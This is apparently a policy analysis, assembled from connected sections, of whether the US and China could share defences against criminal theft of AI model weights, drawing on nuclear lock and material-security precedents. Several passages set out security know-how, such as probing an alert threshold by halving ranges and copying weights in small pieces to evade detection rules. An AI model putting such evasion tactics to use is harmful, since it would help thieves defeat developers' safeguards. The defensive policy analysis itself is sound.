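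American intelligence agencies already send similar warnings to hostile governments. Under a policy called the duty to warn, they tell intended victims about threats to life, though they may withhold details to protect their sources. In December 2017 President Putin thanked Trump for CIA information that had helped Russia stop an attack in St Petersburg. American officials said they had also warned Iran before the Kerman bombings in January 2024. That March, they warned Russia that extremists might attack a concert in Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as provocative, and days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. Rival states can therefore share narrow alerts, but a recipient who distrusts the sender may ignore them or fail to act in time.

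A software alert is much easier to judge than one that says only that an unnamed group is planning something. A Chinese hospital can see whether it runs version 8 and test version 9 for itself.

Even narrow alerts can reveal something about how a developer detects misuse. Suppose an alarm goes off when an account sends more than a certain number of suspicious requests a day, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. A hostile intelligence service could pose as a gang, vary the number of requests and watch for an alert. By halving the remaining range with each test, it could find the limit in ten tests. But the service can already run the same experiment by seeing which accounts the developer closes. It learns more from an alert only if the developer has left the account open to watch it secretly. Developers could make the experiment much less reliable by sending alerts only when there are real victims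 to warn, and by varying the delay.

The alerts would also leave the gang free. To arrest its members, the two governments would have to exchange names and evidence case by case, probably starting with fraud. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, similarly suggests in EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those.

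The two governments would need to practise using the channel before relying on it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Staff could begin by exchanging test messages and warnings about attacks that are already public. These would reveal almost nothing, and each government would learn who answers, how long a reply takes and whether the warning reaches the hospitals.

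## What did nuclear rivals share to keep weapons from thieves?

In its warnings about terrorist attacks, the United States told a rival what an attacker might do. With nuclear weapons, it went further and helped other countries guard their arsenals, even when some of those weapons were aimed at American cities. It had a selfish reason, since a bomb that terrorists stole or a rebellious officer fired could kill Americans too. But it turned down requests when it thought that granting them would reveal how its own weapons worked.

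### A lock inside the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from exploding until someone enters the right code. Slides by the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) list enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among the threats it guards against, but give America's allies as the original motive. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* describes a base abroad where two aircraft with nuclear weapons stood inside a fence in the custody of a single American serviceman. He could hardly have stopped the host country, whose name is still secret, from taking off with the weapons on board. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying such locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands.

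The best public description of how PALs work is a November 2007 *New York Times* story by David Sanger and William Broad, reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007). The lock is essentially a switch in the firing circuit. The right code starts a timer for arming and detonation. After a fixed number of wrong codes, most locks disable themselves, and some set off a small explosion that wrecks the warhead.

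The limit on wrong codes provides much of the lock's protection. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, and a thief who could try one a second would get through all of them in under 12 days. If the lock allows only five tries, the thief's chance of success is one in 200,000, and knowing about the limit doesn't improve that chance.

A thief could still try to bypass the lock, so designers bury it deep inside the weapon. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. The lock's location and its connections to the rest of the warhead are therefore secret, though the idea of a coded switch is public.

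### What Washington told Moscow

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the new locks in a speech at an arms-control conference in Michigan. The speech was public, and the Kennedy administration apparently hoped Soviet officials would read it and copy the idea.

Accounts differ on how much technical detail the Americans gave. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs" with the Soviet Union, and that early PALs were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), describes the Americans sharing only general concepts. Ding's account seems more likely, because a public speech could not have included a secret design, and officials told the *Times* in 2007 that the United States had shared ideas about these safeguards but not the technology.

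Soviet leaders had their own reasons to listen to American advice. According to *Warsaw Pact*, a history of the alliance's nuclear operations, they had worried about unauthorised use even before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At the height of the crisis, Fidel Castro urged Moscow to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American forces invaded Cuba. Soviet leaders emerged from the crisis more determined to keep strict central control of their weapons. They might have tightened that control without any American advice, so it is hard to say how much the speech achieved.

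### Securing Russian material after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, it left roughly 600 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside weapons. The Soviet security system had relied on closed cities and fear of the police, and was poorly prepared for unpaid staff. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. The plant expected to lose a few percent in processing, and he kept his thefts within that allowance. A data thief who knows an alarm's threshold can stay below it in the same way.

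In 1991 Congress began funding a Defense Department programme to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. In 1994 the US Energy Department started a second programme, this one to secure nuclear material. It paid for fences, cameras, stronger doors, seals that show tampering, and gates that detect radiation on people leaving a building. It also replaced paper records with computer inventories, so staff could compare what was in a store with what should have been there.

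Both countries had to decide what visitors could see. According to the *Times*, they declassified some warhead information to make the work easier. Russian officials limited visits to agreed places and named people, and kept Americans out of many buildings in the weapons complex. In some of those buildings, Russian contractors installed the equipment and the Americans checked it through photographs and videos. This protected Russian secrets, but the images couldn't show whether staff would still be using the equipment a year later.

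Engineers also looked for ways to inspect a weapon part without seeing its design. Under a project that the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1996, they built prototype detectors that measured the radiation from a sealed container. An "information barrier" enclosed each detector and showed inspectors only a green or red light, which indicated whether the contents had the agreed properties, such as more than a set mass of plutonium. The three parties never put the system into use.

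The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that the Energy Department had spent about $1.3 billion on nuclear material security in Russia and other countries, and claimed to have secured 175 buildings. The Energy and Defense Departments had spent about $920 million more on Russian warhead sites. The auditors noted that some of the 175 buildings still needed work. Known seizures of stolen material in kilogram amounts date mostly from the early 1990s, and later ones involved grams. The new equipment probably contributed to this drop, as did the recovery of Russian wages, but the figures don't include smugglers who were never caught.

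Most of the work ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Congress moved to cut off the funding, and in December Russian officials told the Americans that they would refuse most help from the new year. Russia had become less willing to be treated as a country that needed aid, and it said it could pay for its own security. The equipment stayed, but American experts could no longer check whether it worked.

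### Nine trips to China's weapons laboratories

American contacts with Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s were much more openly a way to gather intelligence. *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001) is about Danny Stillman, who ran the intelligence division at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory. Between 1990 and 1999 Stillman made nine trips to China and saw nearly all of its secret nuclear weapons facilities. He called his method "ASKINT", for "just ask them". He recorded the names of more than 2,000 scientists, and after each trip he told American intelligence what he had learned.

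Stillman's Chinese hosts asked him for PALs on every trip. Splits in the Chinese military during the Tiananmen crisis of 1989 had shown them that someone might use a weapon without authority. They suggested that the United States provide older locks, which would make Chinese bombs safer without endangering American ones. Stillman passed the request on and thought the world would be safer if Washington agreed.

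The Clinton administration refused to share the locks with China. According to the *Times* story that the USAF Counterproliferation Center reprinted, its experts feared that sharing them would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American systems worked. Coll reports that by the mid-1990s China had turned to Russia for the locks and for other help with nuclear weapons. If so, the refusal kept American designs private, but China got the locks from Russia instead.

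Former US officials disagree about whether the visits favoured the United States. Robert Daniel, a former head of intelligence at the Energy Department who travelled with Stillman, said "we didn't give anything away". Gary Schmitt, a former White House intelligence analyst, thought nobody could hold such exchanges without revealing something, and that the country with the more advanced programme had more to lose. Stillman's account supports Daniel, but Stillman was judging his own work and couldn't easily know what his hosts learned from his questions.

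In a separate programme, American and Chinese laboratories worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. They jointly demonstrated the equipment in Beijing in 1998, but a spying scandal ended the cooperation the next year. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report for American lawmakers, describes suspicions that China had obtained secrets about the W88, then the newest American warhead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* reports that a House committee under Christopher Cox alleged that China had spied on the American laboratories for decades and "almost certainly" still did.

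Chinese scientists denied needing stolen secrets. They told Stillman that they had begun work on smaller warheads in the 1970s and finished it once they had supercomputers. Cox replied that the scientists had given their visitors a mixture of truth and disinformation. The programme on guarding nuclear material stopped, although nothing in the public record shows that it was the route for the alleged thefts.

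Cooperation on material security resumed slowly, and in March 2016 China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre in Beijing. China paid for the buildings, and the US Energy Department supplied equipment and training. Guards and technicians from China and other Asian countries practise there on mock facilities, so American instructors can teach them without seeing how China protects a real site.

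### Pakistan gets the fences but not the locks

Washington considered sharing PALs with Pakistan after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Pakistani army took power in a coup between those dates, and the Carnegie Endowment (1999) warned that political chaos there could lead to a nuclear accident. In *No PALs For Paks*, Lewis (2007) recalls a friend's article from that year arguing for declassifying basic information about PALs. That would have treated Pakistan much as Kennedy's officials had treated the Soviet Union.

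The Bush administration secretly spent almost $100 million over six years to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. The money went on helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences, surveillance systems, radiation detectors and training. The administration didn't provide PALs, although the Center for American Progress mentions rumours from 2003 onwards that it did. Many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to share them because they thought Pakistan's weapons were among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Others feared, as they had with China, that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks.

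Government lawyers also concluded that supplying even protective equipment for the weapons would break American law and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty forbids helping states outside its five recognised nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons, so it is a stronger obstacle to helping Pakistan than to helping China, which is one of the five.

In the 1970s American scientists found a way round legal limits on helping France with its warheads. French scientists described what they were doing, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. People called this "negative guidance" or "20 questions". It gives away more than it may seem to, because 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one design from about a million. The country receiving help also has to describe its own weapons, which was easier for France to accept, as an American ally, than for Pakistan.

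Pakistani officials suspected that the American locks might contain a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable Pakistan's weapons. They also hesitated to show where they used the other equipment, since that could reveal where the weapons were. A former American official said of the programme that "you are never sure what you really accomplished".

Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, argued that the United States should share permissive action links (PALs) with any country that had the bomb, including Iran if it got one. His argument is strong if the only concern is unauthorized use. But making an arsenal safer can also make a larger one more acceptable. According to the New America Foundation's *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, Pakistan went on to build reactors that could produce enough plutonium for a dozen or more weapons a year.

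### What the successful cases had in common

| Recipient | Form of help | Who might take or misuse a weapon or its material | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962 | The idea of a coded lock | Rebellious officers or allies | Shared in public |
| Russia, from 1991 | Fences, detectors, inventories | Underpaid staff, smugglers | Shared until 2014 |
| China, 1990s | Older PALs | Factions in the army | Refused |
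| Pakistan, after 2001 | Fences, detectors, training | Terrorists, insiders | Shared in secret |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | PALs | Terrorists, insiders | Refused |

Every recipient had a real need, and in every case someone other than the two governments might have taken or misused a weapon. These conditions explain why Washington considered helping, but not why it refused some requests, which also met them. The requests it granted differed from those it refused in how close the help came to the weapon. American officials could explain the concept they shared with the Soviet Union without revealing the design, and the equipment they gave Russia and Pakistan could just as well have guarded a bank. Pakistan is the clearest case because Washington gave it fences but refused it weapon locks during the same years.

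Simplicity helped in 1962, but it wasn't always enough to get a technology shared. China asked for older locks, which should have been less sensitive, but still got nothing. Suspicion of China after Tiananmen probably mattered as well as the technology. These conditions are a rough guide because they are based on only a handful of cases.

### Where model weights differ

Nuclear guards can discover a theft by counting, because stolen plutonium is no longer in the store. The count is never perfect, and a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 percent could miss the loss of 8 kilograms, about what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. But a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would not reveal the theft. The developer has to rely on records of who opened the file and how much data left the building, which a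 skilled intruder may be able to falsify.

A single theft also matters more with a model than with a bomb, because a gang that stole a model could give copies to every other gang at almost no cost. Americans therefore have a reason to care whether a Chinese laboratory can keep out criminals, as they did with Russian plutonium stores, and the Chinese have the same reason to care about American laboratories.

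A PAL protects a weapon even after a thief has it. Encryption does the same for a stored weights file, but the developer's machines normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder on those machines may be able to copy them.

The largest difference with AI is that the helper might want to steal what they are helping to protect. Russia had little reason to fear that American engineers would steal its plutonium, because the United States already had more than it needed. Russia worried instead that they would learn about its weapons. An American engineer who helped secure a Chinese data centre could be after the model weights, and so could a Chinese engineer in an American one. The mock facilities at the Beijing centre avoid this problem, because visitors can learn to guard a site without access to anything worth stealing.

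## Could defences against non-state theft of AI models be shared?

The US and Chinese governments each have a reason to want the other country's AI models protected from criminals, since a gang could use a stolen model to attack hospitals in either country. But each government might also want to steal the other's models.

### Who wants to cooperate

The general argument for sharing defences comes from efforts to keep nuclear and chemical weapons away from terrorists. Rival states can deter each other because each has cities and industries to lose, but a terrorist group with no territory is much harder to threaten. States that agree on little else have therefore worked together to control fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Model weights are a natural addition to the materials they cooperate to secure.

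Experts from both countries have made similar arguments. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. *AI risks from non-state actors*, by Chan, a participant in the dialogue, proposes that the two countries agree on common limits for what models will help users do, so that criminals can't pick the more permissive country's models. It also proposes that they share information about people who try to misuse models and set up emergency channels. In a reply to Chan, Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, agrees that preventing such harm is a matter of shared security, not a concession to a rival. Qi adds that cooperation should deal with specific dangers and leave ideology aside, proceed in small steps, and avoid holding back economic development.

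These essays are mostly about people who misuse models through ordinary access. But weight theft would defeat the common limits that Chan proposes, because a thief can retrain the stolen model to remove its safeguards. Other Chinese experts have also seen crime as a promising subject. Zhu had in mind the talks that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to in 2023 when writing *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, and expected discussing AI's use against crime and terrorism to be more fruitful than discussing military AI.

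Governments have said less about theft. In May 2026 Bessent said that talks with China would look for best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) described the aim as keeping such groups from exploiting the models, which could mean no more than stopping misuse of public services. The November agenda reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) had no item specifically about theft.

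*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former American diplomat Kimmel, includes a poll of 13 people who rated twelve possible topics for official talks on feasibility and value. Seven were former US officials with experience of such talks, and six came from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work. Risks from non-state actors had one of the best combined scores. However, the former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The poll is small and relies on Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, so it is at best a rough guide to professional opinion.

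Agreeing to stop stealing from each other would be harder. In 2015 the United States and China pledged not to conduct or knowingly support hacking that steals trade secrets to benefit their companies. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, since it depended on a state's intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. Cooperation against gangs avoids this problem because neither government has to promise to restrain its own spies, but it doesn't remove the suspicion. Semafor quotes the American senator Richard Blumenthal, who opposed the talks partly because of "the likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft".

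Bucknall and colleagues make the most specific proposal for weight security. They suggest joint research on encryption protocols for very large weight files, on ways for outsiders to check a developer's protections without gaining access to the weights, and on common interfaces for the hardware that protects encryption keys. They propose sharing only high-level standards, to avoid revealing weaknesses in existing systems. But they don't say which attackers the standards should stop, and a standard strong enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service would be much less attractive to that service's government.

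### Can defences against criminals be separated from defences against states?

Defences against criminals may be hard to share without also revealing how a developer stops spies, because RAND's list of 38 attack routes suggests that criminals and states can mostly break in the same way. Only eight of the routes are likely to be feasible for states but not for lesser attackers. That leaves up to 30, or 79 percent, that may be open to both. For example, a gang and an intelligence service can both trick an employee out of a password or exploit software that nobody has updated. The list also includes a military takeover of a data centre, which only a state could realistically attempt.

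Each security level includes the ones below it. A developer that describes exactly how it meets SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, therefore also reveals the lower levels of its defences against a rival state.

Sharing defences against gangs could also help a state steal the weights, because a state's attack can include steps that gangs use too. Suppose a state must steal a password, gain wider access to the network, and then read data from a machine that isn't connected to the network. Gangs can do the first two steps but not the third. If each step works half the time, the operation succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. If the developer shares its defences against gangs, and this raises the state's chance on each of the first two steps to 70 percent, the operation succeeds 24.5 percent of the time. That is almost twice as often, even though the developer has revealed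 nothing about the third step.

The figure of 30 is only a rough measure of the overlap. RAND's experts scored how likely each route was to work against an average technology company with basic defences, and a frontier developer may already have blocked criminals from using many of the 30. The figure also doesn't measure how often each kind of thief uses these routes.

A developer that wants to share defences against criminals should consider how specific the information is before considering which attackers the defence is meant to stop, because kinds of knowledge are easier to separate than kinds of attacker. General advice, such as keeping weights on a few monitored machines, helps any developer and is of almost no use to a thief. The addresses of those machines would help both criminal gangs and states.

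### Have AI hacking tools moved the line?

RAND warned in 2024 that its scores described what was feasible at the time and that some could change substantially. Chan argues that small groups without expertise may now be able to gain abilities once limited to military organisations and large states. He doesn't measure this, but tests of recent models support part of it.

In Epoch AI's Firefox test, an open-weight model built working attacks for about $1,000 per release, which suggests that a gang can now do quickly and cheaply what used to require a skilled specialist. The model started from published fixes, so the test doesn't show that it could exploit a flaw nobody had fixed. But open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so gangs won't have to wait long for the next improvement.

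AI has probably done most to narrow the gap between non-state groups and states in thefts that depend on finding and exploiting software flaws. It has done less for thefts that require a physical presence, such as picking up signals that leak from a computer, or years of preparation, such as placing an agent in a job. A state can also protect its hackers from arrest while they work, which AI can't do for a gang.

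Nobody can say with confidence how many of RAND's eight state-only routes are now open to gangs. If gangs could use three of them, gangs and states would share up to 33 of the 38 routes, or 87 percent. Sharing defences against criminals would then reveal even more of the defence against the rival, but helping the rival keep criminals out would also be more valuable, because more gangs would be able to get in.

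### The sharer's sum

Sharing a piece of security knowledge is worthwhile if qL is greater than rD + I. The values in the table are invented, and the losses can be in any unit, such as billions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Fall in the chance that a non-state thief steals a model from the rival | 0.02 |
| L | The sharer's loss from such a theft | 100 |
| r | Rise in the chance that the rival steals a model from the sharer | 0.005 or 0.01 |
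| D | The sharer's loss if the rival does so | 200 |
| I | Value of the intelligence the sharer loses when the rival's systems become harder to enter | 0.5 |

If there is a 10 percent chance that a gang makes a serious attempt on the rival's model this year, and shared knowledge lowers the gang's chance of success from 30 percent to 10 percent, then q is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. The expected benefit to the sharer is 0.02 × 100, or 2.

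If r is 0.005, the expected harm from sharing is 0.005 × 200 + 0.5, or 1.5, and sharing is worthwhile. An r of 0.01 raises the expected harm to 2.5, which is too high. Sharing is worthwhile only if r is below 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points. No developer can estimate the risk of theft by a foreign state that precisely, so the calculation is more useful for comparing kinds of knowledge than for approving a particular exchange.

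The result also depends on circumstances that have nothing to do with what the developer shares.

| Change to the example | Expected benefit | Largest r at which sharing breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.75 percentage points |
| Better AI tools double the number of serious attempts by gangs | 4 | 1.75 points |
| The rival's advice in return cuts the sharer's own risk of non-state theft by 1 percentage point | 3 | 1.25 points |
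| A free model is almost as good as the one at risk, so L is only 25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The third row assumes that a gang does the same damage whichever country it steals the model from. Reciprocity then makes sharing worthwhile at an r of 0.01, where it failed to before. In the last row, the benefit of sharing only offsets the lost intelligence, even if the advice gives nothing away to the rival. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for models with dangerous abilities that no downloadable model has yet.

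The sum includes only the difference that sharing makes. If a Chinese developer would have adopted a measure anyway after reading RAND's report, telling it about the measure leaves q at zero. Some very safe exchanges are therefore nearly useless. This is also a reason to offer practical help, since a developer that has read the same advice for years may still need someone to explain how to follow it.

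### Would a state rather leave its rival exposed?

In the example, a government can't gain from sharing if the intelligence it loses is worth more than 2, even when the rival learns nothing useful for theft. A government might well value it that highly, because an intelligence service with access to a rival's laboratory can learn how capable the next model is and whether the army intends to use it. American officials who want to watch Chinese AI have little reason to help close the routes they use to do so, and Chinese officials are in the same position.

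Some also argue that this visibility keeps the peace. Under one theory of deterrence, a superpower won't make a reckless bid for AI dominance if it expects its rival to notice and sabotage the project. For this to work, the rival must be able to see into the superpower's data centres. A government that lost this view might overestimate its rival's progress and cut corners on safety to keep up, which could intensify an AI race. On the related question of whether disclosing capabilities makes a race more dangerous, Guest and Williams found that results differed between formal models.

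This objection is weaker for defences against criminals than for defences in general. A system built to SL3 should stop a gang, but RAND doesn't expect it to stop a leading intelligence agency. The agency would lose some easy ways in and have to use harder ones, so its loss might be modest. It also can't reserve a weakness for its own use. If an American agency can enter a Chinese laboratory through an outdated login system, a gang may be able to do the same, and the agency might not notice.

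Cooperation can also provide intelligence. Former US officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If the US learned more from the talks than it lost because Chinese systems became harder to spy on, it would gain intelligence overall, and sharing would be easier to justify. But China could make the same calculation for itself, and might send only people who had little to reveal.

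Suspicion about motives is another problem. A Chinese developer that received security advice from Americans would have to wonder whether the Americans had left out a weakness that the NSA was using. It might therefore ignore good advice, which would lower q. Advice from a public standard that Chinese engineers had helped write would be more convincing, because they could check it for omissions.

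### Seven things the two countries could share

The table applies the sum to seven candidates. The ratings are rough judgements that assume the rival's developers would act on what they learned.

| What to share | Help for the rival's defences | Help for the rival as a thief | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security practice | Small to moderate | Almost none | Share |
| Common standards | Moderate | Small | Share |
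| Hardware interfaces | Moderate | Small | Share the interface but not the device |
| Proof of security without disclosure | Possibly large | Uncertain | Research it together |
| Alert about a stolen model | Large once a theft has happened | Moderate | Share with few details |
| Joint exercises | Moderate | Small on an invented network | Share |
| Detection rules | Large | Large | Keep private, with one exception |

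**Basic security practice.** Much of SL2 consists of applying ordinary measures everywhere, such as encrypting disks, requiring physical login keys for sensitive work and moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems. RAND has already published this advice, so repeating it doesn't help a thief, but developers can benefit from help carrying it out. An American engineer could explain, for example, that researchers kept private copies of the weights because the central system was slow, and that a faster system solved the problem. Guest and Williams consider lessons about implementing good practice to be lower-risk, though the engineer should still leave out any problem the employer hasn't solved.

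Bucknall and colleagues think governments may find it easier to agree on common standards that specify outcomes instead of actions. For instance, a standard could require that no employee be able to copy a model's weights without someone else's approval. Each developer would decide who approves requests and keep the names private. One precedent is ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard that sets security requirements for cryptographic devices but lets countries keep their own designs.

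A standard for weight security should name the attackers it covers. If it covered only criminal syndicates and insiders, rival governments would not have to discuss how their developers defend against each other's spies. Developers could still adopt stronger protections privately. The main danger is that states and companies will use the standard to help their own industries, as they often do. For example, a requirement that only one country's chips could meet would do more for that country's chip sales than for weight security. Negotiators could reduce this risk by insisting that the standard specify outcomes that several designs can achieve.

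A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores encryption keys and uses them on request without revealing them. An interface specification lists the requests the module accepts and how it should respond. For example, it might require two people to approve a request and the software to provide a valid signature before the module unlocks a model. Using the same specification, American and Chinese companies could build their own modules to work with the same software.

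They should keep the modules' internal design secret, including the positions of any tamper sensors. A Chinese developer would probably refuse to trust an American device anyway, much as Pakistani officials distrusted American nuclear locks. An interface reveals far less, and outside experts can check it for mistakes. However, like other encryption, a module protects stored weights better than weights in use.

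**Proof of security without disclosure.** Ideally, a developer could prove that it protects its weights without showing how, and simple methods can achieve part of this. Suppose a developer logs 10,000 requests to use the weights and publishes a fingerprint of each entry, so that it can't change the log later. An inspector picks 300 entries at random and checks that two people approved each one. If 1 percent of the entries break the rule, the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

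The inspector in this example still sees 300 entries. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle show that every entry follows the rule without the inspector seeing any of them. Bucknall and colleagues cite research on using such proofs to protect weights while a model is running, and suggest nuclear inspections as a template for outside checks.

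Neither method can detect a theft that the log doesn't record. If a thief photographs a password or copies the weights through an unmonitored machine, all 10,000 entries remain intact. A failed check could also alert the rival to a weakness, and if only successful developers published their results, the rival would suspect that the others had failed. A neutral inspector who reported failures privately would help, though a missing certificate might still reveal them. A backdoor in a jointly designed method could also let one side fake compliance. Joint research seems worthwhile because the methods can be public, but neither government should rely on them yet.

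**An alert that someone has stolen a model** can't prevent the theft, so its value lies in reducing L. If a gang stole an American model that was very good at breaking into hospital networks, a warning could prompt Chinese hospitals to install updates and restrict remote access. Chan points out that criminals may disguise an attack on one country as coming from the other, and a warning could also prevent that misunderstanding.

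A rival government told that a gang had stolen an unreleased American model might try to buy the model or steal it from the gang. An alert should therefore describe only the threat and how to guard against it, without naming the model. If the same precautions would protect everyone, a public warning might be better, since the rival would learn no more than anyone else.

Such an alert works only if the developer notices the theft and someone answers the call, and neither is certain. In 2023, according to Kimmel, the American defence secretary used a line set up for crises to call his Chinese counterpart about a suspected spy balloon, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call.

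**Joint exercises.** Engineers from both countries could practise defending a fictional AI developer whose weights are worthless, just as guards at the nuclear centre in Beijing practise on mock facilities. Organisers might give each team the same network and have a third team attack it with published methods. The exercise would test whether the teams noticed the theft, how quickly they cut off the thief and whether they warned each other. Qi similarly suggests discussing scenarios in unofficial dialogues as an early step.

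Using an invented network keeps the real networks' defences secret only if participants don't recreate those defences on it. An engineer who always checks a certain log first may reveal how their laboratory investigates thefts. Instructors and academics would therefore be safer participants than the people who guard the models, but they would take fewer lessons back to the laboratories.

The two countries can safely share a detection rule that recognises a known piece of criminal malware by its fingerprint. The rule helps other defenders block that program and reveals little about how a developer would notice a new one. But most of the rules that protect weights look for suspicious behaviour. A rule that catches an employee copying weights in small pieces works whether the employee is taking bribes from a gang or from China's Ministry of State Security. If the ministry learned the rule, it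 could tell the employee how to avoid it.

Suppose sharing such a rule makes theft by the rival 5 percentage points more likely. In the earlier example, the expected loss would be 10, plus 0.5 for lost intelligence. To offset this, the rule would have to lower the chance of a gang stealing the rival's model by more than 10 percentage points. That chance was only 3 percent to begin with, so sharing the rule would do more harm than good even if it stopped every gang.
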